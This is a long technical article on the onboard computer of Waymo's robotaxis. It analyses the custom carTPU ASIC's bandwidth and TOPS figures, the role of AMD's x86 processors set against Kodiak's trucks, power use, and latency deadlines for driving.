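A neural network consists mostly of weights, the numbers it learned in training. In 8-bit format, each weight takes one byte. A simple layer uses each weight once per input, for one multiplication and one addition, so it performs two operations per byte. If the carTPU had to load the weights from external memory for each input, it would run at 0.2% of its peak speed.

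Data centres avoid this by batching. They can collect 500 users' requests, fetch each weight once and use it for all 500, which gives the required 1,000 operations per byte. A car with 13 cameras, each taking 10 pictures a second, would need almost four seconds to collect 500 images, which is too long to wait when a cyclist is crossing the road. Waymo says it often operates in "low-batch regimes", meaning that the chip processes one or a few inputs at a time.

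The other solution is to keep the weights on the chip. The 64 MB of on-chip memory could hold 64 million 8-bit weights, or fewer in practice because intermediate results need space too. Fetching 64 MB of weights from external memory takes 0.4 milliseconds, 500 times as long as the 0.8 microseconds the chip needs to use them all once at peak speed. If the weights stay on the chip, it fetches them only once instead of for every image.

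At two operations per byte, the on-chip memory would need to deliver 80 trillion bytes per second to keep the whole array busy. No single block of memory could do that, which helps explain why each processing element has its own memory, divided into many banks that the element can read at the same time.

Two operations per byte is the worst case. A convolution uses the same weights at thousands of positions in one image, so it can keep the array busy without batching. Waymo has not published the size of its encoder, but if the encoder's weights take up much more than 64 MB, the carTPU has to fetch some of them for every input. Using the whole chip's bandwidth of 273 GB/s would lower the requirement to about 590 operations per byte, still far more than two.

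### One ASIC or several

Early reports disagreed about whether the neural networks run on the ASIC. Waymo's post says the ASIC's accelerators extract information from the raw data, which then "feeds into our purpose-built inference engine". (Inference means running a trained network.) The Next Web took the engine to be separate from the ASIC, which it called a front end that only prepares data.

In its Hot Chips talk, however, Waymo listed the carTPU, the image signal processor and the camera inputs as subsystems of one chip, alongside the two GPUs and other circuits designed by outside companies. The inference engine for sensor fusion is therefore almost certainly on the ASIC. The Next Web published its article before the talk and had only the post's ambiguous wording to rely on. It was right that Waymo distinguishes the ASIC from its "core ML brain", which receives the ASIC's output. Waymo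 has not said which chips make up that brain.

The number of ASICs in each car is less certain. SiliconANGLE reports two, with one able to take over if the other fails. Waymo gives no number, but it refers to "these ASICs" and describes a computer with two independent halves. Two is the only figure in the public reports and fits that design. However, SiliconANGLE could have inferred it from the two halves, each of which might contain more than one ASIC.

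### 160 TOPS and "over 1,000 TOPS"

Waymo's post says "these ASICs alone deliver over 1,000 TOPS". Two chips with 160 TOPS each deliver 320 TOPS in total, less than a third of that.

Some reports attribute the whole 1,000 TOPS figure to one chip, including Benzinga's *Waymo Unveils First Custom Robotaxi Chip With More Than 1,000 TOPS* (2026) and AutoTechInsight's *Waymo unveils 5-nm ASIC for autonomous driving system*. That is hard to believe if the figure refers to ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, because a 208 mm² chip would need 4.8 TOPS per square millimetre. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip made with a closely related process, has about 2.4, and much of Waymo's chip is image processing and other circuitry. TechRepublic applies the figure to the ASICs collectively, as Waymo does by using the plural.

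Seven carTPUs would close the gap by providing 1,120 TOPS, but splitting the chips into two equal halves would require eight. Eight chips could draw up to 600 watts in total. A car could supply that much power, but no report mentions anywhere near eight chips.

The more likely explanation is that the figures were counted differently. Waymo described the 160 TOPS as "INT8 by INT8", meaning that both numbers being multiplied have 8 bits. This suggests that the chip may have other modes, perhaps a faster one with 4-bit weights. Chip companies also often advertise a "sparse" figure, which assumes that the chip can skip multiplications by zero and is usually twice as high. If 4-bit weights and skipping zeros each doubled the speed, two chips would reach 2 × 160 × 2 × 2 = 1,280 TOPS, which is over 1,000. But this is guesswork, because Waymo has mentioned neither a 4-bit mode nor a sparse figure.

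The 1,000 TOPS figure may also include circuits outside the carTPU. Waymo says it is for "front-end processing and ML models", and the front end includes the GPUs, whose speed is not public. Public sources don't give enough information to reconcile the two figures. The 160 TOPS figure is more useful for judging the chip because its number format and memory bandwidth are known.

### Why a comparison with Nvidia's computers fails

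Nvidia rates its DRIVE AGX Thor, a computer for driverless cars, at up to 1,000 TOPS for 8-bit integers. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg reported that Waymo's figure would put it on par with Nvidia's latest driving systems. The Next Web objected that this compares one component with complete platforms, and added that Waymo never made the claim.

The objection is sound, because a carmaker can run perception and planning on Thor, while Waymo's 1,000 TOPS leaves out the other GPUs, CPUs and accelerators in the onboard computer. That omission makes Waymo's figure too low for a fair comparison. But the figure is inflated if Waymo counted 4-bit or sparse operations, and also if it added up two halves that do the same work. Nobody outside Waymo knows the size of any of these errors, so they cannot be assumed to cancel out.

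Waymo also says it has increased its raw computing power 20-fold in eight years, which means doubling it about every 22 months. It gives no starting figure, so the total for the whole computer can't be calculated from this either.

Even two correctly matched TOPS figures could mislead, because both are peaks. If a chip rated at 1,000 TOPS were busy 10% of the time, it would average 100 trillion operations per second, while a 160-TOPS chip busy 70% of the time would average 112 trillion (both percentages are invented). At Hot Chips, Waymo argued that achieved performance matters more than peak TOPS. That argument suits a company presenting a 160-TOPS chip, but the example of two operations per byte shows that it is basically right.

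A fair test would run the same neural networks on both computers, one input at a time and at the same accuracy, and measure how long each took. Waymo showed the conference how much its engineers had cut the carTPU's initial latency, but ServeTheHome's account gives no times in milliseconds.

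## The work of the CPU and the AMD chips that could do it

Waymo's ASIC prepares sensor data for the driving system but, as The Next Web noted, does not determine what the car does. That leaves a good deal of work for the other chips in the onboard computer, and there are two public descriptions of it. In August, Waymo wrote that it pairs its machine-learning hardware with CPUs, GPUs and accelerators to manage "critical non-ML tasks like orchestration, data movement, and logging". In December, according to Mitchell, Waymo and AMD linked AMD's processors to perception, planning and real-time vehicle control.

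The work listed in August sounds like administration, while the work listed in December sounds like driving. Either AMD's chips will do more than Waymo's CPUs did in August, or the two lists describe the same work in different words.

### Orchestration, data movement and logging

Orchestration means starting each job at the right time, on the right chip, with the right data. The fusion network can't process the cyclist until the camera, radar and lidar results for the same moment are ready. Sensors don't all record at the same instant, so the software has to compare timestamps. A car at 30 miles an hour covers 67 centimetres in 50 milliseconds, so combining a camera image with a lidar reading 50 milliseconds older would put the cyclist in two places unless the software corrected for the car's movement. The software also needs a rule for late results, such as waiting a little longer, carrying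 on without them or treating the sensor as faulty.

CPUs are much better than GPUs at such chains of decisions. A GPU is fast because groups of its arithmetic units, often 32 at a time, carry out the same instruction together. If half of a group needs one branch of the program and half needs the other, the GPU runs the two branches one after the other, and half the units wait each time. In a program that follows a single chain of decisions, 31 of the 32 units may do nothing useful.

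Data movement is the transfer of data between sensors, chips and memory. A CPU usually leaves the copying to a separate circuit, called a direct memory access engine. It gives the engine the source, destination and size of a transfer, and does other work until the transfer is complete. The software still has to keep a new image from overwriting an old one that another chip is reading.

Logging records sensor data, decisions and faults so that engineers can investigate a collision or collect examples for training. At the 3.3 gigabytes per second assumed earlier, the raw camera data alone would fill about 12 terabytes an hour, so the software presumably selects and compresses what it keeps. Logging must never delay braking or other driving commands, but the records themselves can wait in a queue if the storage drive is slow for a moment.

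### The CPU's part in driving itself

Neural networks do much of the perception and planning in a modern driverless car, but they usually run alongside ordinary code. For example, if a network detects a cyclist in each of two consecutive frames, tracking software has to decide whether it is the same person. The software commonly predicts where each known object should be, compares the prediction with every new detection and picks the best set of matches. Ten objects and ten detections require only 100 comparisons, which is trivial arithmetic, but there are many special cases. A cyclist may disappear behind a van, or two pedestrians may cross paths.

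Planning can also combine a neural network, which proposes several paths, with conventional code, which checks each one for collisions and traffic violations. The code can reject a path as soon as it finds a problem, so some paths take much longer to check than others. Waymo's world decoder already uses a neural network to produce driving actions, and the company has not said how much conventional planning code remains.

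Control takes very little arithmetic. A simple speed controller subtracts the measured speed from the desired one, multiplies the difference by a constant and adds a correction for past errors. It might repeat this 100 times a second. This calculation is better done on the CPU, which would finish it before a GPU could start.

### Why the two statements probably don't conflict

Perception, planning and control all need orchestration, data movement and logging. A CPU that starts the fusion network and delivers its results to the planner, for example, is doing orchestration that supports both perception and planning. The August list is open-ended, since Waymo introduced it with "like". The December wording is also loose, since it has AMD's processors "support" perception, planning and control, which Waymo's own software manages on the onboard hardware, as Mitchell notes.

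The December wording is also close to AMD's usual sales language. When AMD announced its X100 embedded processors earlier in 2026, it said they would accelerate "perception, reasoning and real-time control" and listed the orchestration of AI workloads among the needs of the same machines. AMD's marketing department may well have written the December phrase. That would explain why it differs from Waymo's August post, which two Waymo engineering leaders signed, even if what the chips do has not changed.

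La Rocco suggests that AMD could be involved in the CPU side of Waymo's computer, but considers its exact role open. His German article uses "Steuerung" for "orchestration", which can also mean steering or controlling a vehicle.

The December statement could still be literally true. AMD's CPUs could run conventional planning and control code directly. Some of its embedded x86 processors also contain a GPU and a small neural-network accelerator, so those chips could even run perception networks. If AMD supplies the main CPUs, they almost certainly handle coordination and probably run some planning and control code. They are least likely to run the main perception networks, because Waymo designed its own ASIC for much of that work.

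### Amdahl's law

Accelerators do nearly all the arithmetic in a driverless car, which makes the CPU look unimportant. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl set out in 1967, shows why it can matter a great deal. Speeding up one part of a job saves only time that the job was spending on that part:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improved part took, and s is how many times faster it has become.

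If a driving cycle takes 70 milliseconds on the accelerator and then 30 on the CPU, an accelerator ten times faster would cut the first part to 7 milliseconds and leave the second at 30. The whole cycle would drop from 100 milliseconds to 37, making it only 2.7 times faster, and the CPU would account for 81% of the time.

| Assumed computer | Accelerator | CPU | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 ms | 30 ms | 100 ms |
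| Accelerator 10 times faster | 7 ms | 30 ms | 37 ms |
| Accelerator 100 times faster | 0.7 ms | 30 ms | 30.7 ms |
| Accelerator 10 times faster, CPU twice as fast | 7 ms | 15 ms | 22 ms |

After the first upgrade, making the accelerator another ten times faster saves 6.3 milliseconds. Merely doubling the CPU's speed saves 15.

The law also applies inside the CPU. Suppose 20 of its 30 milliseconds go to steps that each need the result of the previous one, and the other 10 can be divided perfectly among cores. With 16 cores the work takes 20.6 milliseconds, while one core twice as fast finishes it in 15. Kodiak AI, the driverless-truck company that uses AMD's CPUs, describes sensor processing, localization and path planning as work that "cannot easily be parallelized". For that kind of work, the speed of each core matters more than the number of cores.

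The 70–30 split is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If the accelerator took 95 milliseconds and the CPU 5, the same tenfold upgrade would cut the cycle to 14.5 milliseconds, and the CPU would take about a third of it. The example also assumes that the two chips take turns, but a real computer can start the next frame on the accelerator while the CPU finishes the previous one. The upgraded computer could then complete a cycle every 30 milliseconds, though each frame would still take 37 milliseconds from start to finish.

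A bigger objection is that engineers rarely keep the work the same. If the accelerator becomes ten times faster, they may run a network ten times larger, which again takes about 70 milliseconds and gives the car better perception instead of a faster response. They can also replace conventional code with neural networks, which shrinks the CPU's share. Amdahl's law shows only that Waymo's CPUs can become a bottleneck if Waymo improves everything else, not that they are one now.

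AMD makes a similar argument to sell its chips, warning that "GPU-heavy platforms can become CPU constrained" when a robot does perception, inference and control at once. Its evidence is a benchmark by Open Navigation, a robotics company, which compared a developer kit for Nvidia's Thor with a mini PC whose AMD processor was configured to resemble the top X100 model. CPUs can create this bottleneck, but AMD paid for the test, and robot navigation software may load a CPU differently from Waymo's.

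### What x86 offers, and the case for Arm

The best reason for Waymo to use x86 would be software that already works on it. AMD says that x86 lets developers keep existing programs, test them in familiar ways and move applications from workstations to deployed machines. Waymo's older Jaguars have server-grade CPUs, and if those are x86, the company has years of code tuned and tested for that instruction set.

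Ordinary code is easy to recompile for Arm. But engineers may have written the most time-critical routines for x86's own vector instructions, which process several numbers at once, and they would have to rewrite those routines for Arm. They would also need Arm versions of any library that a supplier delivers only in compiled form.

Programs that share data between cores can also contain hidden errors. Suppose one core writes the cyclist's position to memory and then sets a flag meaning "ready". On x86, another core that reads the flag as set will then read the new position. Arm allows the two writes to become visible in the opposite order unless the programmer forbids it. A program that doesn't forbid it may run correctly for years on x86 but very occasionally use an old position on Arm.

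Simulation is another reason to keep the same instruction set. Driverless-car companies test new software over an enormous number of simulated miles in data centres, where x86 servers are common. The same code compiled for different instruction sets can round the last digit of a calculation differently. Usually that doesn't matter, but if two paths have nearly equal scores, the car could choose one and the simulator the other. Running the same compiled program in both places avoids this problem. But the argument is weaker than it used to be, because cloud companies, including Google, now also offer Arm servers.

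The third attraction of x86 is fast cores. AMD and Intel have competed for decades on the speed of individual cores, and the example with sequential steps shows why that helps. AMD also points out that each core in its X100 can process 512 bits with one vector instruction, compared with 128 on competing Nvidia chips. But this width is a feature of particular chips rather than of x86 itself, and it mostly helps with regular arithmetic that an accelerator could also do.

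New automotive computers, such as Nvidia's Thor, usually use CPU cores designed by the British company Arm. Arm licenses its designs, so a chip company can put the cores on the same piece of silicon as its own accelerators, camera inputs and safety circuits. That saves space and shortens the path between CPU and accelerator. Arm also offers cores designed specifically for cars. Carmakers can choose from many suppliers of Arm chips, but essentially only AMD and Intel supply fast x86 processors.

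Many Arm chips use less power than x86 chips, mainly because their designers aimed for low power in phones and similar devices. Power use depends more on the design of the core, its clock speed and the manufacturing process than on the instruction set. A single Arm chip with everything on it would probably be simpler for a company starting from nothing. But x86 could easily be the better choice for Waymo, which already mixes several kinds of chip and may have a large body of x86 software.

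### AMD's embedded processors

Several AMD product families could plausibly do this work, and they differ enough that much remains uncertain without the model name. The four in this table have x86 cores.

| Family | CPU cores | Power | Main markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryzen AI Embedded P100, automotive models | 4 or 6 | 15–45 W | Dashboard displays and other in-car electronics |
| Ryzen AI Embedded X100 | Up to 16 | 45 W in most of AMD's comparisons | Robots, factories, medical equipment, aerospace |
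| EPYC Embedded 2005 | Up to 16 | 45–75 W | Network equipment, storage, aerospace, robots |
| EPYC Embedded 9005 | 8 to 192 | 125–500 W | Network equipment, storage, industrial servers |

The P100 is the one AMD offers in versions for cars. AMD (2026) introduced it in January with two automotive models, the four-core P122a and the six-core P132a. Both tolerate −40 to 105 °C and carry the label AEC-Q100, the car industry's set of stress tests for chips, which includes repeated heating and cooling, humidity and long operation at high temperature. The 105 °C limit applies to the silicon itself, which is hotter than the surrounding air while the chip is working.

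AMD designed the P100 mainly for digital cockpits, the screens and voice controls that drivers and passengers use, and gave it a 10-year life cycle. AMD says the architecture can meet ASIL B, the second-lowest of four levels in the industry's safety standard. Each chip also contains a GPU and an accelerator for neural networks, with 30 TOPS in the smaller model and 50 in the larger.

The automotive versions' cores reach 3.65 gigahertz, compared with 4.5 for the ordinary six-core model. AMD advertises up to 2.2 times the single-thread and multi-thread performance of the previous generation, but a footnote in its announcement puts single-thread performance at an estimated 1.84 times. The lower figure applies to code that can't be divided among cores.

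The X100 has up to 16 cores of the same Zen 5 design, a larger GPU and the same temperature range. AMD says it can run around the clock for up to 10 years in harsh environments, but its announcement of the chip doesn't mention cars or an automotive qualification. Production wasn't due to begin until the fourth quarter of 2026, so the X100 can hardly be in the Waymo computers that were carrying passengers in August. Most of AMD's published comparisons assume 45 watts, but its robotics benchmark used a 120-watt setting, so the chip may not reach the speeds in that benchmark when limited to 45 watts.

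The embedded versions of AMD's EPYC server processors vary widely in size. The EPYC Embedded 2005 has up to 16 cores, uses 45 to 75 watts and can work in the field for up to 10 years, according to AMD. CNX Software's *Up to 16-core AMD EPYC Embedded 2005 Series Zen 5 processors* (2025) also reports up to 10 years of availability. Availability matters as well as service life because a company that wants to build more of the same car in year six needs AMD to still be selling the chip.

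The 2005 series has 28 PCIe lanes, the fast connections between a processor and other chips. Waymo's ASIC uses eight, so the processor could connect to three ASICs and have four lanes left for storage. The processor's memory can transfer about 90 gigabytes per second (16 bytes at a time, 5.6 billion times a second). If Waymo's cameras take 30 pictures a second instead of 10, they produce 9.9 gigabytes of raw data per second. Copying all of it once would use about 20 of the 90 gigabytes per second, because the data must be both read and written. Leaving the raw pixels on the ASIC avoids this copying.

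AMD's *Scalable, Secure, and Efficient Compute for Demanding Embedded Workloads* lists 128 PCIe lanes for the larger EPYC Embedded 9005 series, which AMD promises to supply for seven years. The biggest model has 192 cores and uses 500 watts. Its cores run at 2.25 gigahertz and reach at most 3.7, so it could be slower than a small chip with a higher clock speed on a long chain of dependent steps. The newest series, the 9006, has up to 256 cores, and AMD promises to supply it for seven years too.

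Server processors usually have narrower temperature limits than automotive ones. A car can still use them if its cooling system keeps them within those limits and warms them before a very cold start, but the carmaker has to prove that this works.

AMD could also supply the programmable chips from its former Xilinx business, which it calls adaptive, though not for the x86 part of the agreement. In cars, these chips have mostly been used close to the sensors. AMD (2023) announced that Hitachi Astemo used a Zynq UltraScale+ chip in a stereo forward camera for tasks including image processing. Sony's semiconductor division used the same family, together with smaller Artix-7 FPGAs, in a lidar reference design that AMD announced in March 2024. AMD also sells versions for cars under the prefix XA, including the newer XA Versal chips it promoted in January 2024. Waymo's ASIC now does much of this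 sensor work, which leaves less for an adaptive chip to do in the newest cars.

### Kodiak's trucks

The closest documented comparison is Kodiak's driverless-truck system. On 26 August 2026, six days after Waymo's post about its computer, AMD announced that its EPYC processors power the seventh generation of Kodiak's system. Kodiak is the first driverless-truck company to use them.

Kodiak also runs vehicles with no one in the cab, though far fewer than Waymo. In its second-quarter results call, Kodiak AI (2026) reported 35 customer-owned driverless trucks, up from 20 at the end of 2025. They work day and night in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region of West Texas, where they encounter potholes, cattle guards and dust storms. Kodiak planned to start long-distance driverless highway service by the end of 2026, and in July it rated itself 91% ready on its own scale.

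Besides its work on localization and path planning, the EPYC processor preprocesses data from the truck's cameras, lidars and radars. AMD says that EPYC CPUs "handle" path planning, a slightly stronger claim than that of its customer, Kodiak AI, which says that they "support the path-planning processes". Since the two companies differ even about a system already in use, a single verb in the Waymo announcement is weak evidence of the CPU's role.

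AMD says Kodiak's processor has 80 PCIe lanes, a base clock of 3.15 gigahertz and a maximum of 4.4, and that its clock speeds are 25% higher than those of the device Kodiak used before. GPUs often use 16 lanes each, so 80 lanes could connect five GPUs, or fewer GPUs plus sensors and storage drives. A 25% faster clock can cut the time for the same instructions by at most 20%. In the Amdahl example, a 20% cut would reduce the CPU's 30 milliseconds to 24.

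Neither company names the model, the number of cores or the power consumption. The clock speeds rule out AMD's EPYC 8005 server series, because none of the models AMD lists has a base clock above 2.95 gigahertz. That still leaves a wide range of other EPYC processors.

Kodiak's trucks use separate computers to choose a movement and to carry it out. Two safety computers called Actuation Control Engines do the second job, as Robotics 24/7 explained when Kodiak introduced its fifth-generation truck. They contain processors from the Dutch chip company NXP that manage steering, braking and throttle, so the EPYC chip doesn't operate the brakes by itself. Real-time control can therefore mean at least two jobs, choosing the truck's next movement and making the steering and brakes carry it out. If Waymo's cars divide the work similarly, AMD's chips could support control without sending signals directly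 to the brakes.

Kodiak may also use a large processor other than EPYC. In another announcement, Kodiak AI said it intended to build its next-generation system on an Nvidia design with two Thor computers, which have their own Arm CPU cores. Neither announcement mentions the other supplier. Kodiak may plan to use both, with EPYC doing the sequential work and Thor running the neural networks, or the announcements may concern different generations of the truck.

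The Kodiak case makes a literal reading of the December statement more credible, because AMD's CPUs already help plan the path of vehicles with no driver. But it is a poor guide to which chip Waymo needs. Waymo's ASIC does much of the preprocessing that the CPU does in Kodiak's truck, so a smaller processor might be enough. A truck also has more room for a large computer than a taxi, and chip prices matter less for a fleet of 35 vehicles than for one of thousands.

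### Power, heat and driving range

The onboard computer runs on the battery that moves the car, and Waymo says that its design maximizes battery efficiency. The company has not published the computer's power consumption. Assume that it uses 1 kilowatt and that the car averages 25 kilometres an hour in city traffic:

1,000 watts ÷ 25 kilometres per hour = 40 watt-hours per kilometre

Assuming the car itself uses 200 watt-hours per kilometre, which is typical for a mid-sized electric car, the computer adds 20% to that consumption. With an assumed 80-kilowatt-hour battery, the range falls from 400 kilometres to 333.

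At 100 kilometres an hour the same computer uses only 10 watt-hours per kilometre, because the car covers each kilometre in a quarter of the time it takes at 25 kilometres an hour. A taxi that waits half an hour with its computer fully on uses half a kilowatt-hour without covering any distance. The computer therefore uses the most energy per kilometre in slow city driving, which is most of Waymo's business.

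Waymo's fleet average of about 1,300 miles a week is roughly 300 kilometres a day. At 25 kilometres an hour that takes 12 hours, and the computer uses 12 kilowatt-hours. The electricity would cost less than two dollars at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The time is probably worth more than that, because a 50-kilowatt charger needs about 14 minutes to replace the energy, and the car can't carry a rider while it charges. (The price and the charging speed are assumptions.)

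Published research suggests that the example is high but not absurd. Gawron and colleagues (2018), in *Life Cycle Assessment of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, estimated that sensors, computers and communication equipment could raise a vehicle's energy use by 3% to 20%. That range includes energy used because of extra weight and air resistance, which the 40 watt-hours leave out. They also found that smoother driving and other benefits of automation could more than offset the increase.

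Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman (2023) calculated in *Data Centers on Wheels* that a billion driverless cars, each driving an hour a day with an 840-watt computer, would cause about as many emissions as all the world's data centres did at the time. The 840-watt figure shows that researchers consider a power consumption near 1 kilowatt realistic, though Waymo, with a few thousand cars, is far from having a fleet of that size.

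Nearly all of the computer's electricity turns into heat. In Waymo's cars, the battery's liquid cooling system removes this heat, according to SiliconANGLE. One kilowatt of heat would warm about three litres of water a minute by 5 °C. On a hot day in Phoenix, the car may have to chill the coolant with its air conditioning. If that takes one unit of electricity for every two units of heat removed (an assumed ratio), the computer's electricity use, including cooling, rises from 40 to 60 watt-hours per kilometre. In a cold winter, the heat can help warm the battery.

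A computer that uses less power therefore also needs less supporting equipment. Kodiak's fifth-generation truck had 130% more GPU and 60% more CPU processing power than its predecessor but used less electricity. This let Kodiak halve the size of the truck's power system and reduced the need for cooling, Robotics 24/7 reported.

The AMD chips vary widely in how much power they would use. Waymo's computer has two independent halves. If each half had one AMD processor running at its full rated power, two P132a chips would use 90 watts, or 3.6 watt-hours per kilometre at 25 kilometres an hour. Two EPYC Embedded 2005 processors would use up to 150 watts, or 6 watt-hours per kilometre. Two of the 500-watt EPYC models would use the entire assumed kilowatt, leaving no power for the other chips, so they are very unlikely in a taxi.

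Between those extremes, a faster CPU can be worth the extra electricity. If 100 more watts doubled the CPU's speed in the Amdahl example, the cycle would shorten from 37 milliseconds to 22, and the car would use 4 more watt-hours per kilometre, or less than 2% of its total consumption.

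## Response time and missed deadlines

The driving cycles in the Amdahl's law example took exactly 37 or 22 milliseconds. Real cycles vary in length, and a computer that is fast on average can occasionally be far too slow.

### Latency, throughput and predictable timing

In a driverless car, latency is the time from a sensor reading to the resulting driving command. Throughput is the amount of work a computer finishes per second. A computer can have high throughput and still respond late if it works on many inputs at once, like an assembly line. In an invented example, one computer finishes 30 camera frames a second but always has 15 in progress, so each frame takes half a second. Another finishes only 10 frames a second but takes 80 milliseconds for each. If a cyclist swerves just after the cameras take a picture, the first computer responds after 533 milliseconds, with 33 spent waiting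 for the next picture and 500 processing it. The second responds after 180 milliseconds, with 100 spent waiting and 80 processing.

Timing also has to be predictable. A computer that usually takes 60 milliseconds per cycle but sometimes takes 600 has a good average but still misses a 100-millisecond deadline on its slow cycles. High percentiles of latency are called tail latency. The 99th-percentile latency, for example, is the time within which a computer finishes 99% of its cycles.

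That deadline is the usual one for driverless cars. In *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving* (2018), Lin, Zhang and colleagues noted that drivers take about 600 milliseconds to react to an expected interruption and 850 to an unexpected one, while the fastest possible human action takes 100 to 150. They argued that a driverless car should react faster than all of these and update its picture of the traffic at least ten times a second. The target also matched industry specifications of the time. But it comes mainly from a comparison with human reaction times, and nobody derived it from the crashes a car could avoid by meeting it.

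### What a tenth of a second costs

At 65 mph, a car travels 2.9 metres during 100 milliseconds of latency and 0.29 metres during 10 milliseconds. At 30 mph, which is closer to the speed of most of Waymo's driving since it paused freeway rides, a car travels 1.3 metres in 100 milliseconds.

Weng and Yun (2026), in a paper on a driving network that can switch between image resolutions, add this travel to the braking distance:

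stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) + speed × latency

A car travelling at 29 metres a second needs 60 metres to brake, assuming it decelerates at 7 metres per second squared. A latency of 100 milliseconds adds 2.9 metres, which is less than 5% of that distance, but it matters because a braking car is still moving fairly fast a few metres before it stops. If an obstacle is exactly 60 metres ahead, a car with no latency just stops in time, while a car with 100 milliseconds of latency hits it at 6.4 metres a second, or 14 mph. With 10 milliseconds of latency, the car hits it at about 4.5 mph.

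### Waymo's "pixels-to-actuation" measure

Waymo calls the delay between the first pixel of sensor data and the car's action "pixels-to-actuation". This is more useful than the speed of any one chip because it includes the time data spends waiting or moving between chips. According to ServeTheHome, Waymo measures its own ASIC more narrowly, from the first pixel in to the embedding out. That measure excludes planning and control, so shortening the narrower delay may reduce the full delay by a much smaller percentage.

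Waymo's August post includes a chart of pixels-to-actuation latency, with older results in red and newer ones in blue. In the caption, Waymo writes that it has "significantly lowered" the latency by optimizing "across every percentile". If so, the slow cases have improved as well as the average, which is the right goal. But the post doesn't give the latency in milliseconds, the number of cycles measured, or the traffic conditions. It also doesn't specify whether the newer results come from new chips, new software or both, so the chart doesn't show what a particular CPU contributes.

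The start and end points of the measure are also a little vague. A lidar can take 100 milliseconds to complete one rotation, according to Waymo's summary of its research on streaming object detection. If the software waits for the full rotation, the oldest points are 100 milliseconds old when processing starts. The end point, "actuation", could mean that the computer has sent a command or that the wheels have turned.

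*End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) reports an average delay of 499 milliseconds in a car driven remotely over a 5G connection. The network accounted for about 15 milliseconds. Actuation, including the physical movement of the steering, took roughly 270 milliseconds, which a faster processor would not shorten. The researchers estimated the actuation time by subtracting the other delays from the total.

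### How much delay is too much

Weng and Yun tested the 100-millisecond target by adding delay to a camera-based driving model in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, with 12 test drives per configuration. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the car completed at least 92% of its routes. Collisions rose sharply at 150 milliseconds. At 200 milliseconds, the car crashed on 83% to 100% of its routes and completed almost none.

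*SWIFT* (2026) reports a more gradual decline for a different model, tested on 220 simulated routes with three random seeds each. Its driving score was 76 with a delay of 100 milliseconds, 50 with 500 and 11 with 1,000. At the longer delays in both experiments, the car also made progressively fewer decisions per second, so the results can't separate the effect of late commands from that of infrequent ones. They suggest 100 milliseconds is a reasonable target, but the delay at which driving collapses depends on the software.

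How dangerous a missed deadline is depends especially on what the car does while it waits. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave one driving model a 500-millisecond deadline in simulation and made the car repeat its last command whenever the model was late. The car collided on 80% to 90% of routes. When they instead froze only the camera image, in random bursts of up to one second or up to three seconds, and let the model keep replanning with current speed and position, collisions stayed near their normal level. A planned path stays usable for longer than a fixed steering angle because the car can keep comparing its position with the path and correcting its steering.

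### Latency measured on real computers

Lin and colleagues built a driving system from published algorithms and timed it on recorded street images from a single camera. On a server with 16 CPU cores, localization took 40.8 milliseconds on average, which was within the deadline, but 294 milliseconds at the 99.99th percentile. The neural networks for detecting and tracking objects were far too slow on the CPU. Accelerators cut the tail latency of the whole system from 9.1 seconds to 16.1 milliseconds, though some of the accelerator figures came from earlier publications and simulation.

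These results from 2018 are good evidence for accelerators, but an experiment with one camera leaves out much of the data moving through a real car's computer. He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured a full-size driverless vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. They recorded the time from perception to a driving decision during five ten-minute runs, excluding sensor capture and actuation.

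| | Whole path | Moving data between programs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 522 ms | 369 ms |
| 95th percentile | 789 ms | 522 ms |
| 99th percentile | 1,037 ms | 692 ms |
| Slowest | 1,418 ms | 917 ms |

Moving data took 71% of the average time. Autoware's programs exchange data through ROS 2, a messaging system for robots, which often converts and copies the data on the way. For localization only, He and Shi replaced this system with memory that the programs share, which raised localization's output from 7.5 to 9.5 updates a second. They project that using shared memory throughout Autoware would cut the average time to 290 milliseconds. Waymo's latency is probably far lower, because its engineers design the software and much of the hardware for each other.

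Huang and colleagues also took measurements in a full-size laboratory car running the newer kind of driving model, which uses one large neural network for most of the task. One such model, DriveVA, took 1.03 seconds to run on the car's GPU, but 1.50 seconds passed between reading the newest image and finishing the plan. Nearly all of the other 0.47 seconds went to converting and preparing the images and publishing the results. The car used each plan until the next one was ready, so the plan in use was typically based on an image 2.26 seconds old.

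The time a model alone takes to run also varies greatly with the set-up. *FlashDrive* (2026) reports 704 milliseconds for Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo 1, and 155 milliseconds after software improvements. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports 99 milliseconds for what appears to be the same model on a high-end Nvidia GPU. A latency figure is of little use unless readers also know the hardware, the software, and where the measurement starts and ends.

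### One late cycle in 10,000

If a car completes 10 driving cycles a second and one in 10,000 is late, it has a late cycle every 1,000 seconds, or about every 17 minutes. A taxi that drives 12 hours a day would have about 43 late cycles daily. Late cycles barely raise the average cycle time. If normal cycles take 80 milliseconds and late ones take one second, the average is 80.09 milliseconds.

A single late cycle is usually harmless because the car can keep following the previous plan, which covers the next few seconds. Control also runs on its own schedule. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) describes an Autoware configuration in which control runs every 30 milliseconds and object detection every 100, so the car can keep correcting its steering while detection is late. A late cycle is dangerous when something new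 happens during it, such as a cyclist appearing from behind a van, and the car has no distance to spare.

Huang and colleagues tested this tolerance on the road, with a safety driver and a top speed of 4 metres a second (9 mph). They added delays to the plans of a model that already took about 0.8 seconds. The model completed all six trips with an extra delay of 0.5 or 1.0 seconds, but the safety driver had to take over on both trips with an extra 2.0 seconds. Delaying every plan is a much harsher test than one late cycle, but the car was moving slowly. It covered at most 4 metres in one second, a distance that a car at 65 mph covers in 138 milliseconds.

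Several late cycles in a row are more worrying. Late cycles are probably not independent, because a hot chip stays hot for many cycles and a crowded junction stays crowded. If they were independent, two in a row would occur on average once in 100 million cycles, or once every 116 days of non-stop driving. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in a paper on sharing one chip among many driving networks, cite measurements in which the networks' 99th-percentile running time was up to 3.3 times the mean. This is partly because busy scenes contain more objects, so the computer may be slowest when the car most needs a quick response.

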